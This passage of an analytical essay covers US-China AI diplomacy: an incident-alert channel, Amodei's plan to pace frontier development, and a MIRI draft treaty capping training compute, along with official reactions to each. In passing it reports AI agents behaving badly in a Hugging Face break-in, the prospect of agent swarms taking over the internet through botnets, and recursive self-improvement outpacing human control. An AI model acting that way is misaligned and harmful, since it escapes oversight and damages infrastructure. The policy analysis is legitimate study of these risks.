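A low threshold would produce so many alerts that officials might stop reading them carefully, while a high one would miss near-accidents, which are often the best warning of a real accident. Neither rule covers the theft of the model, although that could be the most dangerous of the three events.

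The two governments can start without a perfect list of incidents, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up their hotline in 1963. But that hotline connected two leaders who would use it in a rare crisis, while AI incidents could be frequent, technical and hard to interpret. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would separate research accidents from deliberate attacks and take anything that affects the command of nuclear weapons straight to the leaders.

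An alert would also have to be believable. Christopher LaRoche writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. An attacking government might also claim to have lost control of an agent. To rule that out, the country under attack might ask for logs, or for proof that the operator had shut the agent down. The company that built the agent might not want to hand over either.

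Companies are also a problem at an earlier stage. Triolo says that both governments would first need rules requiring their own large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to assess the reports. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, also wants mandatory reporting. At a forum in Hong Kong, he said that the two countries should align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must report. Gong and Gao Wen, another senior Chinese AI expert there, had rejected American calls to slow frontier development, yet the panellists saw room for cooperation through the dialogue and the channel. For these experts at least, putting development first did not rule out exchanging warnings.

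Most of what the channel still lacks is administrative, and neither government has publicly blamed the other's aims for the gaps. It is still early, but lack of time will no longer be a good excuse if the channel has no staff or contact points a year after the Washington summit.

### How much the relationship allows

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. He still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

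Chan thinks the American lead helps, because Trump's confidence in it gives him more freedom to approve talks. Both views can be right. A government that feels ahead can risk exchanging warnings, but it will not want to limit itself if it might lose its lead. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

McGuire's pessimistic argument depends on both countries wanting to lead in AI. If China cared only about using AI in its factories, the narrow gap between the two countries' best models would matter much less to either government. Like McGuire, Chan does not base this pessimism on the two countries wanting different things from AI.

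The Chinese think tank CICIR argues for a minimum framework that could survive the US-China rivalry. It would have to keep working when the two governments are quarrelling about something else, as they were over chips in November, which favours a few simple duties that neither side would gain much by suspending. Shared definitions of risk, which CICIR has also called for, would fit. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

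A minimum framework might also never expand. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would go deeper, because it could delay products that both countries want and would raise the question of who checks compliance. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods could be a first step, since it obliges nobody to use them. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that he expects federal cooperation to be slow and that California could start building trust and institutions with China first, although a state cannot speak for the American military or change export controls.

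Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content, for now, with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could name the officials who would send and receive an alert. Neither country would have to give up any chips or any part of its lead to do this.

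## Proposals to slow or limit frontier AI

The incident channel does not restrict what American and Chinese companies can train. A limit on frontier development would require each government to give up part of what it wants from AI, so it is a harder test of whether different visions obstruct agreement. Neither government had accepted such a limit by early December 2026.

### Pacing the frontier

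In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees cannot commit their companies, but two months later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used the same phrase for his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. Amodei says this has begun across the industry and could outpace people's ability to control the results. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. He fears that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

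Under Amodei's plan companies would go on training models, but would take longer to make them safe and would let outsiders confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside experts lasting access, much like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
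- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan within two days. But Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist, points out in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that none of them named a rate of progress.

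According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei describes four possible levels of agreement with China. The first would ban AI help with biological weapons, and the second would require tests of powerful models before release. The third would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The fourth would be a full pause, which he considers unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify.

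Amodei argues that the United States should keep its AI lead while pursuing a slowdown, and that widening the lead over the next three to five years would give Washington and Beijing more room to negotiate limits later. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. The Commerce Department restricted that remote access in November.

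Sinha thinks the plan never resolves the tension between slowing down and widening the lead. He compares it with the race model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader may pause while the laggard sprints to overtake. In that model, he says, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips doesn't have the same effect. Amodei could reply that the model also includes the size of the gap between the two sides, and that a laggard far enough behind has less reason to sprint.

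Amodei became more opposed to a pause during 2026. In June, after Anthropic had raised the idea, he told Good Morning America (2026) that "we should be willing to at least try", provided that every relevant company and country agreed and outsiders could verify it, but he did not expect China to act responsibly. Fudan University also interpreted Anthropic's proposal as a conditional pause that would need both the United States and China. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

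Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, since it was preparing to go public and competes with Chinese companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Ten months before Amodei's essay, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposed a much deeper agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. The researchers think developers are not on track to control superintelligence, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify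 a halt.

The treaty's main limits are on training. They count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer's chips perform to produce a model.

| Activity | Rule | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited | Monitoring of chips |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval | Monitoring, and inspection for unapproved methods |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed | None |
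| Owning more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent | Allowed only in monitored facilities | Sales records, intelligence, power use, inspections |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence | Prohibited | Interviews, intelligence, whistleblowers |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is low, at a hundredth of the threshold South Korea's AI law uses to identify the most powerful models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would prohibit training another model on that scale.

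Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a plausible rate of 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. A company with a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the rule on medium-sized training runs fairly quickly, but would struggle to complete a run large enough to be prohibited.

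That protection would weaken if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 81 times fewer, or about 1.2 × 10²², and the same small cluster could train it in under three weeks. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to watch.

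The United States and China would both have to join the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years. The two governments would run the treaty through an executive council, which could admit others later. While the council had only two members, neither could outvote the other, so China would avoid the position the Soviet Union rejected in the Baruch Plan.

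Other states would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that refused could face sanctions. Members would also stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty. If these steps failed to stop a state from pursuing superintelligence, members could take other measures to disrupt its project. A government that wants sovereign AI would have to accept rules written mainly by Washington and Beijing. Sinha has a similar complaint about Amodei's plan. He ranks India third in AI and says every measure meant to slow China would also slow India.

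### The replies from Washington and Beijing

Bessent had rejected a pause at a public event on 8 September, four days before Amodei published his essay. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that reported the remark, argued that the administration should still discuss the pace of AI with Beijing.

The day after the essay appeared, Donald Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). On 14 September, he called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

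China's foreign ministry replied the same day. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance." The ministry also said that AI affects the "well-being of all humanity" and that countries should develop it in an open and inclusive way, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

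News outlets treated Guo's statement as a rejection of slowing down, and it probably was one. But he was answering a question about an essay that described a Chinese lead as a "grave danger" and proposed curbs on China's chips. His quoted words don't address the speed of development, so they don't show how Beijing would respond to a proposed slowdown without those curbs.

The state-run newspaper Global Times more bluntly called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of "containment provisions". In a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newspaper accused Amodei of wanting to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

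The head of China's Ministry of State Security had just called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. He saw AI as a possible threat to political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. The site adds that Beijing regulates AI strictly at home but is unwilling to accept outside limits on developing it.

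Neither government seems to have replied to the draft treaty.

### Purpose, rivalry and distrust

Trump's reason combines a vision of AI with rivalry. He wants AI partly so that the United States can lead, so an agreement that let China catch up would sacrifice something he values, even with better inspection. Bessent's reason on 8 September was distrust that China would stop. This objection would lose its force if inspectors could show that Chinese companies had stopped. But Bessent also shares Trump's view of the importance of leading in AI. Sinha quotes him as saying that if China took the lead "nothing else would matter".

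The right to develop comes most directly from a vision of AI's purpose. A government that expects growth from AI has reason to resist anything that delays it. But the foreign ministry described this right in very general terms and did not identify any use of AI that a slowdown would prevent. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would have little immediate effect on factories that use existing models. The draft treaty would affect them more, because it would stop Chinese companies from training better models for them.

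Beijing suspects that a slowdown would protect the American lead. That suspicion comes from rivalry and could arise even if both governments wanted the same thing from AI. Amodei's plan gives it some basis, because he wants export controls to continue and the American lead to grow before the hardest negotiations. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power.

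Under the draft treaty, the United States would instead lose its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the treaty's disadvantages for the country. Trump's fear that a slowdown would help China is therefore more reasonable as an objection to the treaty, while China's fear that a slowdown would help the United States is more reasonable as an objection to Amodei's plan. Negotiators would have to find terms between those of the two proposals, and might manage it without changing what either country wants from AI.

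Amodei also has mixed reasons for rejecting a pause. He objects partly because of what he thinks AI is for, since he expects it to cure diseases and reduce poverty, and partly because of rivalry, since he does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

How a proposal describes the other side may also matter. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, policy adviser Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after being called authoritarian and a grave danger. He cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though he admits that the study did not examine political leaders.

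### A trade between two visions

Falcucci suggests that governments may agree more easily on what everyone could lose than on what each could gain. There is also an argument that differences in what they hope to gain could help them agree.

Suppose one government wants AI only for factories, farms and clinics, while another wants to lead, partly because it fears that its rival will build superintelligence first. The first government can get most of what it wants from existing models and systems built for one task, so it loses little by promising never to build superintelligence. If the second could verify that promise, it would no longer have that fear, and it could slow down too and sell its rival more chips for ordinary uses. The worked game allowed for such a bargain, and Washington and Beijing have already traded concessions on one subject for concessions on another, as they did with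 H20 chips and rare earths.

The draft treaty contains part of this bargain. It would let people keep using today's models and would exempt safe, specialized AI such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues also argue that even a government that doesn't fear losing control of AI could support a halt, because a halt would reduce other dangers such as mass unemployment. That argument could appeal to China's State Council, which wants AI to create jobs.

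But the ambitious government would have to accept the limit as well. If only China gave up superintelligence, it would still be exposed to an American accident and would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the American system. For the trade to work, Washington would therefore have to agree to give up the prize that Trump says decides everything. Selling more chips to China would also conflict with Amodei's plan and the November export rule.

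### Why the trade might fail

The same chips and general models serve both purposes, which would also complicate aid modelled on the ozone fund. Scher and colleagues propose inspecting large clusters to deal with this, checking first whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. They hope tamper-resistant controls built into chips will later allow more uses with fewer inspections. Until then, a Chinese hospital group or car maker with more than 16 advanced chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

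It is also hard to separate useful AI from dangerous AI. The treaty sets its limit in computing operations because inspectors can estimate them, but nobody knows how many operations produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues therefore set the limit low and allow members to change it. Their exceptions apply most clearly to systems with one task, but improving the versatile agents that AI Plus promotes would often mean improving general models.

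The research ban would affect productivity too. Chinese companies short of chips depend on methods that produce good models with less computing power. These methods lower the cost of AI for a small factory, but they also make it possible to train a forbidden model on a smaller cluster. Scher and colleagues would prohibit much of the research on these methods and accept the lost productivity.

The assumption that China wants only productivity is also doubtful. DeepSeek is aiming for AGI, and AI Plus promotes AI development as well as adoption. If large Chinese companies want both cheap tools and superintelligence, Beijing would give up more by agreeing to a limit than it would if China wanted only productivity. It could still impose a limit on those companies, but it would want more in return. The United States also wants productivity, so the two governments have less to exchange than their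 official statements suggest.

Scher and colleagues do not rely on any such exchange. They concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development. But they argue that leaders who understood the danger would find the will to act, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They would begin with confidence-building and transparency, then add stricter measures as support grows. On this view, governments would need to become more afraid to reach agreement, but they could keep their different hopes for AI. Their fear would have to be strong, because under the treaty both governments would give up many of the benefits they expect.

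### What inspectors would have to see

Whichever reason brought governments to sign, each would want proof of at least five things:

- where the other side's advanced chips are
- whether the chips are running a model or training one
- how many operations each training run uses
- whether developers are using only approved methods
- whether researchers have stopped the prohibited work

Counting new chips is the easiest part because few companies make them, but Scher and colleagues say existing chips must be found too. They do not think voluntary registration would be enough, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Remote checks are still at an early stage, so inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to data centres. Xi has not promised such access, and Trump opposes even much weaker international rules.

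Amodei's speed limit might be harder to check than the treaty's cap. He compares it with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which produced the missile limits of 1972. Sinha objects that satellite images can be used to count missiles but not to find out whether an AI in a data centre is training its own successor. Evaluators inside a company could find out, but Sinha doubts their independence because the company invites them and keeps some power to redact what they write, whereas bank examiners work for the regulator. An agreement with China would require similar access to Chinese laboratories for American evaluators or others whom Washington trusted, and China would surely demand the same in return.

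Inspection would also not stop a government that broke the treaty openly. Such a government would still have its chips and might build superintelligence before anyone could intervene. Destroying existing chips and dismantling the factories that make them could lengthen the warning to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose not to require this, accepting a greater risk of cheating so that people could keep the benefits of current AI, such as its use in hospitals and factories.
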